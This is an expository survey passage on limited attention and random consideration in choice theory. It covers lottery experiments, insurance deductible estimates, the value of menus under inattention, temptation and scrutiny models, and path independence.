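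- Lottery 1 pays 50 or 0 tokens with equal probability.
- Lottery 2 pays 30 or 10 with equal probability.
- Lottery 3 is a half-and-half mixture of lotteries 1 and 2.
- Lotteries 4 and 5 mix lotteries 1 and 2 respectively, half and half, with a lottery z that is not on any menu.

Suppose someone prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2, and set the utilities of these lotteries at 2 and 0. Lottery 3 then has utility 1. If z has utility 2w, lottery 4 has utility 1 + w and lottery 5 has utility w. The ordering of the five lotteries depends only on where w lies relative to −1, 0, 1 and 2. These numbers divide the line into five intervals, so five strict orderings are possible. Five others are possible for someone who prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1.

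The table gives the p-values from the June 2019 version of the paper. A low value counts against the model.

| Model | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random utility, any ordering | .53 | .09 | .90 |
| Random utility, expected utility only | < .002 | < .002 | < .002 |
| Weights on sets, expected utility | .41 | .48 | .70 |
| Random categories, expected utility | .02 | | .42 |
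| Independent noticing, expected utility | .02 | | .27 |

Random utility with unrestricted orderings is not rejected at any cost at the 5 per cent level, but it is rejected at the medium cost at the 10 per cent level. Expected utility with full attention is rejected at every cost. Expected utility fits once people can overlook lotteries according to weights on sets. Random categories and independent noticing are rejected at the low cost but not at the high cost. The paper reports no separate p-values for these two models at the medium cost. It rules them out there because both are special cases of random utility, so that conclusion also holds only at the 10 per cent level.

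A comparison across costs gives stronger evidence against full attention. Since each person faced the same menus three times, one distribution μ should explain the choices at all three costs. The test rejects random utility on this basis (p < .002), but it does not reject the model with weights on sets, which combines a single μ with attention that can vary with the cost (p = .66). Random utility here treats the default as an ordinary option, so it can explain a rise in the default's share only by a change in tastes. The final version of the paper, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), reports the same conclusions about the two models.

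The estimates suggest that inattention leads people to choose worse options when choosing is hard. With weights on sets and a standard one-parameter family of risk preferences, up to 24 per cent of people chose a worse option than they could have at the high cost, compared with 17 per cent at the medium cost and 4 per cent at the low cost.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants met the costs in the order high, medium, low, so they had already seen the same lotteries twice when the arithmetic became easy. The test for weights on sets divides by estimated attention probabilities, which magnifies sampling error and may make it hard to reject a false model. The default is also not the worst option for everyone. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of .75 prefers 12 certain tokens to four of the five lotteries, and the method would misclassify their caution as inattention.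 Aguiar and colleagues report evidence that their participants were less cautious than that.

Wei (2024), in *Random Attention Span*, analysed the same lottery data with a model that lets attention depend on tastes. The model uses data on when people stop and choose, and does not require variation in menus. The estimated distribution of preferences broadly agrees with the one from weights on sets.

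### Separating tastes from attention in the field

Outside experiments, people often all face the same menu, so economists look for a variable that shifts tastes but not attention, or attention but not tastes. In a 2008 study of computer sales, Michelle Goeree assumed that advertising affects whether people consider a computer but not how much they like it, and that the reverse is true of processor speed.

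In *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle use prices to separate attention from risk aversion in households' choices of insurance deductible. A deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays itself, so a policy with a lower deductible gives more cover and costs more. Suppose that everyone notices the high deductible but only some people notice the low one. If the low deductible is so cheap that anyone who compared the two would take it, its market share, say 40 per cent, equals the share of people who notice it. If its market share is 10 per cent at a higher price, a quarter of those who notice it are cautious enough to pay that price. Repeating the calculation at other prices gives the whole distribution of risk aversion. This works if prices are unrelated to both risk aversion and attention.

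The data cover 7,736 American households that bought car and home insurance for the first time between 2003 and 2007. All households could choose from the same deductibles, but at very different premiums. The premium for collision cover with a $500 deductible was $53 at the 1st percentile and $565 at the 99th.

For collision cover, Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that every household noticed the $1,000 deductible and 92 per cent noticed the $500 one, but far fewer noticed the others. They also estimate that the $250 deductible would be the most common choice if every household noticed every deductible. When they assumed almost full attention instead, estimated average risk aversion fell by about 32 per cent. The average household would pay $431 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000 under the model with limited attention, but only $300 under the one with almost full attention.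 If an analyst wrongly assumes that households noticed the lower deductibles, their choice of higher ones looks like a greater tolerance for risk.

The popularity of the $200 deductible is the clearest evidence that risk aversion alone doesn't explain households' choices. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 raises the premium by as much as lowering it from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay for the first reduction should therefore also pay for the second, which gives twice as much extra cover. For almost every household, $200 is never the best of the three. But about as many households chose it as chose $100 and $250 combined. Adding a random shock to the utility of each option, as most applied work does, can't produce this pattern. Random consideration can, if people notice $200 much more often than $100 or $250, but the model doesn't explain why they would.

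The estimates also suggest that attention depends on tastes. Risk-neutral households considered each of the safer deductibles 15 per cent less often than extremely risk-averse ones. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 21 per cent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, independence fails in this market, and stability is the safer assumption.

The assumption that prices don't affect attention can fail too, for example if a large bill makes people study their options. If people consider every product, a price rise for product A changes the demand for B by as much as the same price rise for B changes the demand for A. But suppose customers compare insurance plans only when the price of their own plan rises. A rise in that price then sends some of them to a rival, while an equal fall in the rival's price goes unnoticed. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*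 (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that such asymmetries in demand reveal how often people consider each product, and recovers tastes and attention in a laboratory experiment from final choices alone. *Identification and Inference for Pure Random Coefficients Models with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) shows that choices and product attributes from a single cross-section can identify the distributions of tastes and attention under a wide range of attention rules.

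Some recent papers study options that people can't choose, rather than options they overlook. Among those that Wang reviews, Aguiar and Kashaev (2025) use repeated choices by the same people to recover the joint distribution of tastes and unobserved menus. Agarwal and Somaini (2026) use one set of variables that shifts tastes and another that shifts which options are available.

### Menus that depend on tastes

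Stability fails when people with different tastes see different menus. Kashaev and Aguiar mention household surveys, where income determines the budget and may be related to tastes. Delivery apps and online shops choose menus to suit each customer.

Wang's theorem that rational people can then produce any choice frequencies uses the whole-menu explanation from the start of this section. Each person orders the dish they like best from the menu they see. The mix of tastes can differ between menus because the restaurant or app decides who sees which menu.

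Wang also gives a formula for what the observer can still learn if everyone reads the whole menu they are shown. Let P(a, A) be the share of the population who would choose a if everyone saw menu A. Then:

- P(a, A) is at least the share of people who chose a from a menu that contained all of A.
- P(a, A) is at most 1 minus the share of people who chose some other member of A when a was also available.

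In Wang's delivery example, this formula gives a range of 45 to 50 per cent for the sushi place. The lower bound is .5 × .9, the share of all users who ordered sushi from the longer feed, which shows all three restaurants. The upper bound is 1 − .5, because half of all users chose the pizzeria when the sushi place was available. Narrower bounds would require further assumptions.

With data from several cities, the observer can find the exact shares. Suppose the app uses the same rule in every city, and the probability that it shows someone a given feed depends only on what that person would order from it. Let s be the probability that it shows the shorter feed to a sushi lover, and p the probability for a pizza lover. Suppose that in one city 5 per cent of all users see this feed and order sushi, and 45 per cent see it and order pizza. In another city the figures are 8 and 18 per cent. Dividing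 each figure by the matching probability gives the share of sushi or pizza lovers in the city, and the two shares must add up to 1:

.05/s + .45/p = 1 and .08/s + .18/p = 1.

The only solution is s = .1 and p = .9, so sushi lovers are half of the first city and 80 per cent of the second. The method needs at least as many cities as there are options in the feed, and the cities' tastes must differ enough. It gives wrong answers if the app uses different rules in different cities, for example while testing a new one.

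## What random consideration does to the value of a menu

A diner who expects to overlook dishes has reason to care which restaurant they go to, even if they know exactly what they like. To them, a menu is worth the expected utility of the best dish they will notice on it. Adding a dish can raise or lower that value, depending on the attention rule. Except where a paper is named, the calculations below are not from the literature, but readers can check them by hand.

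### Flexibility without doubt about taste

Suppose steak is worth 10 to a diner, chicken 6 and eating nothing 0. The diner independently notices each dish with probability .5. Then {steak} is worth .5 × 10 = 5, {chicken} is worth 3, and {steak, chicken} is worth 5 + .5 × .5 × 6 = 6.5. The diner always prefers steak, but wants chicken on the menu for the evenings when they don't notice the steak.

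These values have Kreps's form. The states are again the sets of dishes that the diner would notice if they were available, and each of the four sets has probability 1/4.

| Dish | Notices both | Notices only steak | Notices only chicken | Notices neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steak | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The best utilities in {steak, chicken} are 10, 10, 6 and 0, which average 6.5. The same construction works for random categories. Every such diner therefore satisfies both of Kreps's conditions.

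Conversely, any ranking that satisfies Kreps's conditions could come from a diner who likes all dishes equally and overlooks some of them. In Kreps's proof, V(A) is the sum of the negative weights w(K) over all closed menus K that contain A. We can treat each K as a type of evening that occurs with probability proportional to −w(K) and on which the diner notices exactly the dishes outside K. The diner then notices nothing on menu A exactly when A lies inside K. So V(A) is higher when the diner is less likely to miss everything on A, and a diner who values every dish at 1 and the default at 0 ranks menus as V does.

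For the ranking {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken}, the weights in the proof were −1 for {steak}, −2 for {chicken} and −1 for the full menu. The inattentive diner then notices only chicken with probability 1/4, only steak with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. The full menu is therefore worth 3/4, {steak} 1/2 and {chicken} 1/4. This diner makes the same choices between restaurants as Kreps's diner, who reads everything and wants steak on nine evenings out of ten.

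So uncertain tastes with full attention and a fixed taste with random categories produce the same rankings of menus. An observer who sees only choices between restaurants could not tell which one is at work.

### What orders add

What a diner orders can rule out some explanations based on taste. A diner might read the whole menu, value chicken at 3 every evening, and value steak at 10 on half of all evenings and at 0 on the rest. The menus {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken} are then worth 5, 3 and 6.5, as before. But this diner orders each dish from {steak, chicken} with probability .5, while the inattentive diner orders steak with probability .5, chicken with probability .25 and nothing with probability .25.

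Orders still can't rule out the moody diner described earlier, who reads everything and whose moods are now the four states in the table. This diner also ranks menus exactly as the inattentive one does, and both sometimes order every dish that improves a menu, as Ahn and Sarver's axioms require. Other observations could separate them:

- Bring the diner a steak without asking. This is worth 10 to the inattentive diner, twice as much as the menu {steak}. It is worth only 5 to the moody diner, the same as the menu.
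- Have the waiter read the menu aloud. This raises the value of {steak, chicken} from 6.5 to 10 for the inattentive diner and does nothing for the moody one.
- Add a second steak that differs only slightly from the first. If the inattentive diner notices the two steaks independently, the value of {steak} rises from 5 to 7.5. For the moody diner, the gain shrinks to nothing as the steaks become more alike.

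Because a menu is a set, listing the same steak twice leaves the menu's value at 5, but adding a second steak that differs even slightly raises the value to 7.5. This jump violates the continuity axiom in Dekel and colleagues' model of menus of lotteries.

If the observer already knows that inattention is the cause, and the diner notices each dish independently, order frequencies determine the ranking of the dishes and the probability of noticing each one, as Manzini and Mariotti proved. Choices between restaurants can add what order frequencies don't show, which is how much better one dish is than another. If a diner notices steak with probability .3 and chicken with probability .5, and still prefers the menu {steak} to the menu {chicken}, steak must be worth more than 5/3 times as much as chicken.

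### When one dish crowds out another

With other attention rules, a longer menu can be worse. Take Brady and Rehbeck's weights on sets, with weight 1 for the empty set, {steak} and {chicken}, and .1 for {steak, chicken}. Let steak be worth 10 and chicken 1. Then

V({steak}) = 10/2 = 5 and V({steak, chicken}) = (1.1 × 10 + 1 × 1)/3.1 ≈ 3.87.

The diner is better off without chicken on the menu, so condition 1.3 fails and no set of future tastes can explain the ranking. Adding chicken hurts the diner because they seldom notice both dishes, and on some evenings they notice only the chicken when they would otherwise have noticed the steak.

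Under this rule, the value of the longer menu is a weighted average of the old menu's value and the average value of the consideration sets that contain the added dish. Adding a dish therefore helps exactly when those sets are worth more on average than the old menu. Here they are worth (1 + .1 × 10)/1.1 ≈ 1.82, compared with 5 for the old menu. Adding chicken would do no harm if chicken were worth at least 4.5, or if the weight of {steak, chicken} were at least .8.

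The diner orders steak half the time from {steak}, and from the longer menu orders steak with probability .35, chicken with probability .32 and nothing with probability .32. Random preferences over the two dishes and the default can produce all of these numbers, so orders alone wouldn't reveal the problem. But someone with such preferences would never pay to have chicken removed. Together, the diner's orders and preferences over menus violate Ahn and Sarver's Axiom 2, because the diner often orders chicken even though adding it doesn't improve the menu. An unforeseen taste for chicken would also violate the axiom, but it would make the diner indifferent to having chicken on the menu, whereas this diner would pay to remove it.

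A dish can also add more to a menu than it is worth alone if it reminds the diner of a better dish. Suppose the diner notices steak with probability .5 and fish with probability .8, and that noticing fish always makes them think of steak, as in Li, Tang and Zhang's model of linked options. If steak is worth 10 and fish 1, {steak} is worth 5, {fish} is worth .8 and {steak, fish} is worth 9, so adding fish to {steak} raises the menu's value by 4. These values don't fit Kreps's formula with a default worth 0 in every state, because there a union can't be worth more than the sum of its parts. The ranking of the three menus does fit, so an observer would need choices among lotteries over menus to see the difference.

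### Axioms for an inattentive person's welfare

The closest thing to an axiomatic treatment is by Manzini and Mariotti (2013), in *Imperfect Attention and Menu Evaluation*. They compare menus, alternatives that the person simply receives, the situation of having nothing, and lotteries over all of these. Four of their axioms are standard. Every menu is better than nothing, and the ranking is complete and transitive, continuous, and satisfies independence for lotteries. The other two concern attention:

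- Receiving an alternative is strictly better than choosing from a menu on which nothing is better than it.
- Adding an alternative that is at least as good as everything on a menu makes the menu strictly better.

The first axiom holds because the person might miss the best dish. The second is consistent with many kinds of search. Someone who reads until they find a good enough dish either finds the new top dish or does no worse than before. The second axiom fails if the person misses the new dish but it still distracts them from other good dishes, for example by pushing those dishes further down a list.

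Manzini and Mariotti's Theorem 1 states that the six axioms hold if and only if the value of each menu is the expected utility of the best noticed option, with independent noticing probabilities that are the same for every menu. These probabilities come from a simple formula. If a is the best option in A, and A − a is the menu without it, then

γ(a) = [V(A) − V(A − a)] / [u(a) − V(A − a)].

The numerator is what the person gains from being able to choose a, and the denominator is what they would gain from receiving it. In the first example, the ratio for steak is (6.5 − 3)/(10 − 3) = .5.

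The theorem is false as stated, and the crowded diner is a counterexample. Receiving steak is worth 10 and receiving chicken is worth 1, while the menus {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken} are worth 5, 0.5 and 3.87. All six axioms hold, but the formula gives steak a noticing probability of 0.5 in the one-dish menu and (3.87 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5) ≈ 0.35 in the two-dish menu. If noticing probabilities did not depend on the menu, the two-dish menu would be worth 5.25.

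The proof goes wrong where it compares two menus on which a is the best option. It writes the longer menu as a lottery between a and the rest of the menu, but gives the rest the probability from the one-dish menu. The lottery's probabilities then add up to 1 only if the two noticing probabilities are equal, which is what this step was meant to prove.

If no two alternatives tie, the six axioms allow the attention an option receives to depend on the worse options on the menu but not on the better ones. Brady and Rehbeck's rule has this property whenever all the weights are positive, because removing the best option raises all the other probabilities by the same factor.

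One extra condition restores the theorem. Suppose the menu {a} is as good as a lottery that gives a with probability λ and nothing otherwise. Then, for every menu B with nothing better than a, the menu {a} ∪ B must be as good as a lottery that gives a with probability λ and B otherwise. The condition makes the probability of noticing a the same in all menus where it is the best option. Removing the best options one at a time then gives the formula for independent noticing.

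*Imperfect attention and menu evaluation* (2014), an earlier version, attributes menu-independent attention to preference for flexibility in its abstract. Kreps's condition 1.3 isn't strong enough to guarantee that independence either. If the value of {steak, chicken} in the first example is 6 instead of 6.5, the longer menu is still better than both of its parts, but the formula gives steak a noticing probability of 3/7 next to chicken and 1/2 alone.

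Manzini and Mariotti's Theorem 2 drops the axiom about adding top options. Attention may then vary with the menu, as long as adding a better alternative never increases the attention paid to existing ones. Adding a better dish can therefore lower the value of a menu. Suppose a diner notices chicken, worth 8, with probability .9 when it is the only dish. The restaurant then puts a chef's special worth 10 on the first page in its place, and the diner notices the special with probability .2 and the chicken with probability .5. The value of the menu falls from .9 × 8 = 7.2 to .2 × 10 + .8 × .5 × 8 = 5.2.

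#### What values don't show about attention

The value of a menu is an average, so different patterns of attention can produce the same value. Suppose again that steak is worth 10 and chicken 6. A diner who notices only steak half the time and only chicken the other half values the menu at 8. So does a diner who notices steak with probability 5/7 and chicken with probability 1/2, independently, since 50/7 + 2/7 × 1/2 × 6 = 8. Manzini and Mariotti present a ranking of this kind as one that independent noticing can't produce, but the second diner produces it. The two diners can be told apart by their orders, since the first orders chicken half the time and the second only one time in seven.

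#### Whose ranking is it?

Manzini and Mariotti intend their ranking to describe how well off an inattentive person is with each menu, not how that person would choose between menus. Similarly, a misanthrope is better off living alone than in a commune, whether or not anyone offers them the choice. Manzini and Mariotti doubt that an inattentive person could choose between menus in Kreps's way. Someone who overlooks a dish will think the menu doesn't have it, and someone who sees every dish when choosing the restaurant has no obvious reason to miss any later. They prefer to imagine a well-informed parent or doctor choosing for the person.

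This objection is strongest for a single visit to an unfamiliar restaurant. A regular customer can know from experience that they skim long menus when tired, without knowing which dish they will miss tonight. People who ask a friend to narrow down the options seem to know this about themselves. But the first step of Kreps's framework requires the person to know what is on each menu, so the framework suits people who read the menus carefully at home and then order in a hurry.

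The welfare interpretation is useful when choice data are limited. The set of hospitals near a patient rarely changes, so an analyst may see choices from only one menu and can't check how choices vary across menus. Manzini and Mariotti suggest testing their axioms with clinical outcomes and patients' reported satisfaction instead. For example, an analyst could check whether patients do better on average after an excellent hospital opens.

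### When whole restaurants go unnoticed

People can also overlook an entire restaurant. Suppose three restaurants serve one dish each, a, b and c, and everyone prefers a to b and b to c. A person notices each restaurant independently with probability .5, goes to the best one they notice, and stays at home if they notice none.

| Restaurants | Serves a | Serves b | Serves c | Stays at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
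| {a}, {b} and {c} | .5 | .25 | .125 | .125 |
| {a, b} and {c} | .5 (for {a, b}) | | .25 | .25 |

Before the merger, {a} and {b} together attract 75 per cent of people. The merged restaurant attracts only 50 per cent, which violates Heydari's merging additivity. Reorganisation invariance also fails, because the share of {c} doubles although its rivals still serve the same dishes. Both properties still fail if we leave out the people who stay at home, because the combined share of a and b among the rest falls from 86 to 67 per cent.

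The merged restaurant loses customers only because it has one sign instead of two. Everyone who notices it goes there, but an observer who saw only its falling share might conclude that people dislike longer menus.

Merging additivity holds again if people notice individual dishes rather than restaurants. Someone who notices a and b independently notices at least one of them with probability .75, and goes to the merged restaurant whenever they do. The restaurant that serves c keeps its 12.5 per cent. Comparing choices before and after a merger can therefore test whether people overlook dishes or whole restaurants. There seems to be no published set of axioms for choices by people who overlook whole menus.

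### Other reasons to prefer a short menu

Several published models give other reasons why a longer menu can be worse. In all of them, {steak} can be better than {steak, chicken}, but they differ in what the diner does next.

*The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva 2008) models people who dislike having to think. In one example, three phone companies offer 3, 6 and 40 calling plans, and each list includes all the plans on the shorter ones. A customer may prefer the company with 6 plans because 40 are too many to compare. The value of a menu is an expected best utility, as in Kreps's formula, minus the disutility of thinking, which is zero for a menu with one option. To separate the two parts, Ortoleva considers lotteries over menus in which the person must choose an option from every menu before the draw, so even an unlikely menu takes thought.

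Ortoleva cites an experiment by Salgado, in which people could choose from 50 lotteries or let a computer replace them with five picked at random, which they couldn't see in advance. The computer's offer was taken by 48 per cent of participants, and by 32 per cent when the original set had 25 lotteries. The results were about the same whether or not people expected to learn which lottery would have been best, which counts against fear of regret as the cause. Crowding out could still explain them, since someone who expects to miss the good lotteries among 50 may prefer a list they can read properly. To tell crowding out apart from Ortoleva's explanation, one would have to check how well people choose from all 50, because people in Ortoleva's model put in the effort to choose well, whereas inattentive people choose badly.

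Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, subtract a penalty of κ log |A| from the value of a menu with |A| options. Each option also gets a random shock, so that choices from menus follow the logit formula, a version of Luce's rule. Without discounting, the value of a menu is

V(A) = log Σ exp(v(a)) − κ log |A|,

where the sum runs over the options in A. With κ = 0, every added option helps. With κ = 1, an option helps only if exp(v) for that option is above the menu's current average, so two equally good dishes are worth exactly as much as one. The crowded diner follows a similar rule, but compares the new consideration sets with the old menu.

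The parameter κ has no effect on orders, so an observer can infer it only from choices among menus or from their timing. People with κ = 0 like to decide early, and people with κ of at least 1 like to put decisions off. An observer can still use orders to distinguish this model from independent noticing, which violates Luce's rule.

#### Temptation and mistakes

In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model, a person ranks alternatives by a utility u when they are calm, and feels a temptation v when they choose. With the notation of Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, and a single temptation, the value of a menu is

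V(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(a).

The person chooses the option with the highest u + v and suffers from forgoing the most tempting one. Such a person always values the union of two menus at no more than the better menu and no less than the worse one. The inattentive diner in the first example values the union at 6.5 and its parts at 5 and 3, so the diner is not a case of temptation.

A tempted diner can value menus exactly as the crowded diner does. Suppose the tempted diner has u = 5 for steak and u = .5 for chicken, and finds chicken more tempting by 1.13. If they resist the chicken, {steak, chicken} is worth 5 − 1.13 = 3.87. Both diners then assign the same values to {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken}, so even their choices between lotteries over these menus can't distinguish them. But the tempted diner orders steak every evening, while the crowded diner orders it only about a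 third of the time. Reading the menu aloud would help only the crowded diner.

Orders are also useful in the theory of temptation. Stovall gives a ranking of menus that fits two versions of the model with several possible temptations. A particular taste governs choice half the time in one version and two thirds of the time in the other, so the ranking alone cannot determine that taste's probability. Stovall's solution is to let people rank sets of menus, which shows when they want the option to commit.

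Mistakes are harder to distinguish from inattention. Manzini and Mariotti list Koida's *Anticipated Stochastic Choice* among the models in which people make errors in carrying out their choices, and concede that such people may also satisfy their two attention axioms. Suppose a diner who prefers steak to chicken orders chicken by accident one time in ten. If steak is worth 10 and chicken 1, adding chicken to a menu with only steak lowers the menu's value from 10 to 9.1. If the diner instead notices each dish independently, adding any dish that is better than nothing raises the menu's value. A menu with one dish also helps distinguish the two, because the error-prone diner can't order the wrong dish from it, but an inattentive diner can still miss the only one.

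#### Scrutiny and regret

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, study people who expect others to judge their choices with hindsight. For example, a doctor chooses a set of treatments, sees a report about the patient, and then picks a treatment from the set. Once the patient's true condition is known, the doctor's payoff falls by K times the gap between the outcome of the chosen treatment and the best outcome any available treatment would have given.

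In their example, the two types of patient are equally likely, and the report either raises the probability of type 1 to .6 or lowers it to .4.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

With the first two treatments, the doctor's expected outcome is 6. Perfect hindsight would give 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K. Adding the experimental treatment raises the expected outcome to 6.5 and the outcome with perfect hindsight to 10, so the longer menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. A doctor with K above 1/3 prefers not to have the experimental treatment available.

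Scrutiny affects which menu the doctor wants but not which treatment they pick from it, because every treatment on a given menu is judged against the same hindsight standard. Treatment choices therefore reveal the doctor's private information. Combined with that information, the ranking of menus reveals K, but the ranking alone gives only a lower limit.

Cheung and Wang's main axiom, conservatism, distinguishes scrutiny from crowding out. Under this axiom, adding an option can't make a menu worse if, in every state, something already on the menu is at least as good. The crowded diner violates it by wanting chicken off the menu even though steak is always better for them, so scrutiny could not explain their preference.

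The table compares the models on two of these tests and on what people order. The second column is about a dish that is better than nothing but worse than another dish on the menu in every state.

| Model | Is a one-dish menu as good as receiving the dish? | Can adding an always-worse dish do harm? | Orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noticing | No | No | The best dish noticed, or nothing |
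| Weights on sets | No | Yes | The best dish noticed, or nothing |
| Thinking aversion | Yes | Yes | The best dish for the person's taste that day |
| Choice aversion | Yes | Yes, if κ > 0 | Logit, whatever κ is |
| Temptation with self-control | Yes | Yes, if it is tempting | The dish with the highest u + v |
| Scrutiny | Yes | No | The best dish given private information |

Fear of regret has a different effect on choice, because it can make people more likely to choose nothing when they have more options. Buturak and Evren (2016), in *Choice Overload and Asymmetric Regret*, assume that people expect to regret a bad purchase but not the decision to buy nothing. Suppose a shopper will turn out to like either rose jam or hibiscus jam, with equal probability. The right jam is worth 5, the wrong one 1 and no jam 0. If a shop has only one of the jams, the shopper buys it, because it is worth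 3 on average and there is no other jam to regret not choosing. If the shop has both, the shopper will regret the wrong choice by 4 half the time. When regret counts double, either jam is worth 3 − .5 × 2 × 4 = −1, so the shopper buys nothing. Monotonic attention can't produce this effect if people choose the default only when they notice nothing.

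## When the order of options or of choices matters

A choice can depend on the order in which a menu lists its options or on the order in which a person compares them, for example by settling on a meat dish, then on a fish dish, and then choosing between the two. A theory that treats menus as sets can't represent the listing order, but it can represent the order of comparison. The parts of a menu are also menus, so an observer can check whether choosing in stages changes the result.

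### Choosing in stages

Suppose a diner picks steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak. When all three are available, they compare two dishes and then compare the winner with the third. The dish left out of the first comparison always wins. For example, they end up with fish if they start with steak and chicken, and with steak if they start with chicken and fish.

In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition that excludes this. Let C(A) be the set of options that a person might pick from menu A. The choice function C is path independent if, for all menus A and B,

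C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B).

The person can therefore narrow down A first and compare only the remaining options with B. If C(A) always contains exactly one option, path independence means that the person maximises one strict ordering.

If C(A) can contain several options, the condition also allows choices that no single ranking explains, even with ties. Danilov and Koshevoy's *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* gives the example of someone who picks the highest and the lowest option under some ordering. The diner who wants either the hottest curry or the mildest one chooses this way, and might pick mild or hot from the full menu of mild, medium and hot, and either curry from any menu of two. A ranking that explained the choices from menus of two would have medium tied with both mild and hot, so medium would also be among the best of the three.

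Danilov and Koshevoy note that shortlisting the k best options is also path independent. With three curries, someone who likes medium least and shortlists their two favorites has the same choice function as the diner who wants an extreme. We can't tell from this function whether a person has two tastes or one taste and a habit of shortlisting.

*Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences and Their Applications* (2025) cites a result by Aizerman and Malishevski, who showed in 1981 that path independence is equivalent to two conditions together:

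- An option that the person might pick from a menu is also a possible pick from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Removing options that the person would never pick from a menu doesn't change the possible picks.

To see that these conditions are sufficient, take any menus A and B. By the first condition, every pick from A ∪ B that belongs to A is also a pick from A, so all the picks from A ∪ B lie in C(A) ∪ B. Replacing A ∪ B with C(A) ∪ B therefore removes only options that the person does not pick from A ∪ B, and by the second condition the picks stay the same.

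The first condition is also part of the ordinary theory of revealed preference. That theory's other condition is that if an option can be picked from each of several menus, it can also be picked from their union. This condition can fail under path independence. Medium curry can be picked from {mild, medium} and from {medium, hot}, but not from the full menu.

### Path independence in Kreps's model

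Suppose Kreps's diner strictly ranks the dishes in each subjective state, and let C(A) be the set of dishes that are best in A in at least one state. This function is path independent, meaning that C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B). In any state, the best dish in A ∪ B is either in B or the best dish in A, so it is in C(A) ∪ B. It is also the best dish there, because C(A) ∪ B is a subset of A ∪ B. This holds in every state, so the two menus have the same set of possible picks.

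Conversely, *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that every path-independent choice function that picks something from each menu comes from a finite list of strict orderings in this way. So if an observer knows only which dishes a diner ever orders from each menu, random preferences could explain those choices exactly when they are path independent.

Kreps's map f has a similar property. It adds to a menu every option that would be worthless there, and it satisfies

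f(A ∪ B) = f(f(A) ∪ f(B)).

If two restaurants merge, it therefore makes no difference whether each one first adds the dishes that would be worthless on its own menu.

The proof uses three facts about f, which make it what mathematicians call a closure operator. The menu f(A) contains A, applying f twice is the same as applying it once, and f(A) lies inside f(B) whenever A lies inside B. It follows that A ∪ B lies inside f(A) ∪ f(B), which lies inside f(A ∪ B). Applying f to all three menus gives

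f(A ∪ B) ⊆ f(f(A) ∪ f(B)) ⊆ f(f(A ∪ B)) = f(A ∪ B),

so the menus in the chain are equal.

The map f adds options and C removes them, but each determines the other if no state has ties. A dish outside A belongs to f(A) exactly when adding it to A leaves C(A) unchanged, and C(A) contains exactly the dishes whose removal would make A worse. An observer can thus predict which dishes a diner might order just by asking the diner to rank restaurants. In the curry example, removing medium from the full menu leaves it just as good for the diner, while removing mild or hot makes it worse.

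This link fails when options are tied. If a kitchen serves the same steak on white and blue plates, removing either one leaves the menu just as valuable to the diner, so the method predicts that the diner orders neither.

Chambers, Miller and Yenmez (2015) show what remains of Kreps's theorem if people can't compare every pair of menus. For example, a diner who might want either steak or chicken can't compare a restaurant that serves only steak with one that serves only chicken. In this setting, one of Kreps's conditions, with a few mild additions, means that there is a closure operator f such that menu A is at least as good as menu B exactly when f(A) contains f(B).

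### Average choice

Choosing in stages is harder to define when choices are random, because the result of the first stage is a probability distribution and not a dish. One solution is available when the options are points in a space, such as lotteries, or recipes that differ in salt and chilli. The average choice from A is

ρ*(A) = Σ a × ρ(a, A),

where the sum runs over the options a in A. This average is itself a point in the space, so it can be an option on a new menu.

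Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2018), in *On path independent stochastic choice*, point out that averages are also easier to record. If a restaurant sells n items, customers can combine them into 2ⁿ meals. Recording how often each meal is bought takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, but recording the average takes only n, the sales of hamburgers, fries and so on.

For average choice, Plott's condition says that if A and B have no options in common, then

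ρ*(A ∪ B) = ρ*({ρ*(A), ρ*(B)}).

Luce's rule fails this test. Under this rule each option has a fixed positive weight u(a), and

ρ(a, A) = u(a) / Σ u(b),

where the sum runs over all b in A. The odds between two options are therefore the same in every menu that contains both.

Suppose three curries contain 0, 1 and 2 spoons of chilli, and every possible curry has the same weight. The average choice from the full menu is 1 spoon. If we average 0 and 1 first, we get 0.5, and the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. If we average 1 and 2 first, we get 1.5, and the average of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75. The hottest curry has a weight of one third in the direct average but one half in the first staged average, because the curry with 0.5 spoons replaces two curries but has the weight of one.

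Other weights don't solve the problem. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, give a short proof. Let m be the average choice from {a, b}. For the staged average to equal the direct one when a third option is available, m must have as much weight as a and b together:

u(m) = u(a) + u(b).

As b approaches a, so does the average m. If u is continuous, the equation becomes u(a) = 2u(a) in the limit, which is impossible because weights are positive.

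### The general impossibility

The problem goes beyond Luce's rule. *Path Independent Choices* (Kalai and Megiddo, 1978) and *On Path Independent Randomized Choice* (Machina and Parks, 1981) showed that no continuous average choice satisfies Plott's condition. Continuity means that a small change in an option changes the average only slightly.

The two requirements conflict only if the options vary in at least two dimensions. If curries differ only in chilli, a diner who always orders the hottest one satisfies both requirements. If they differ in both salt and chilli, a diner with one fixed ranking still satisfies Plott's condition, but two very different recipes can be almost equally good. Adding a pinch of salt to one can make the diner choose the other, so the average jumps.

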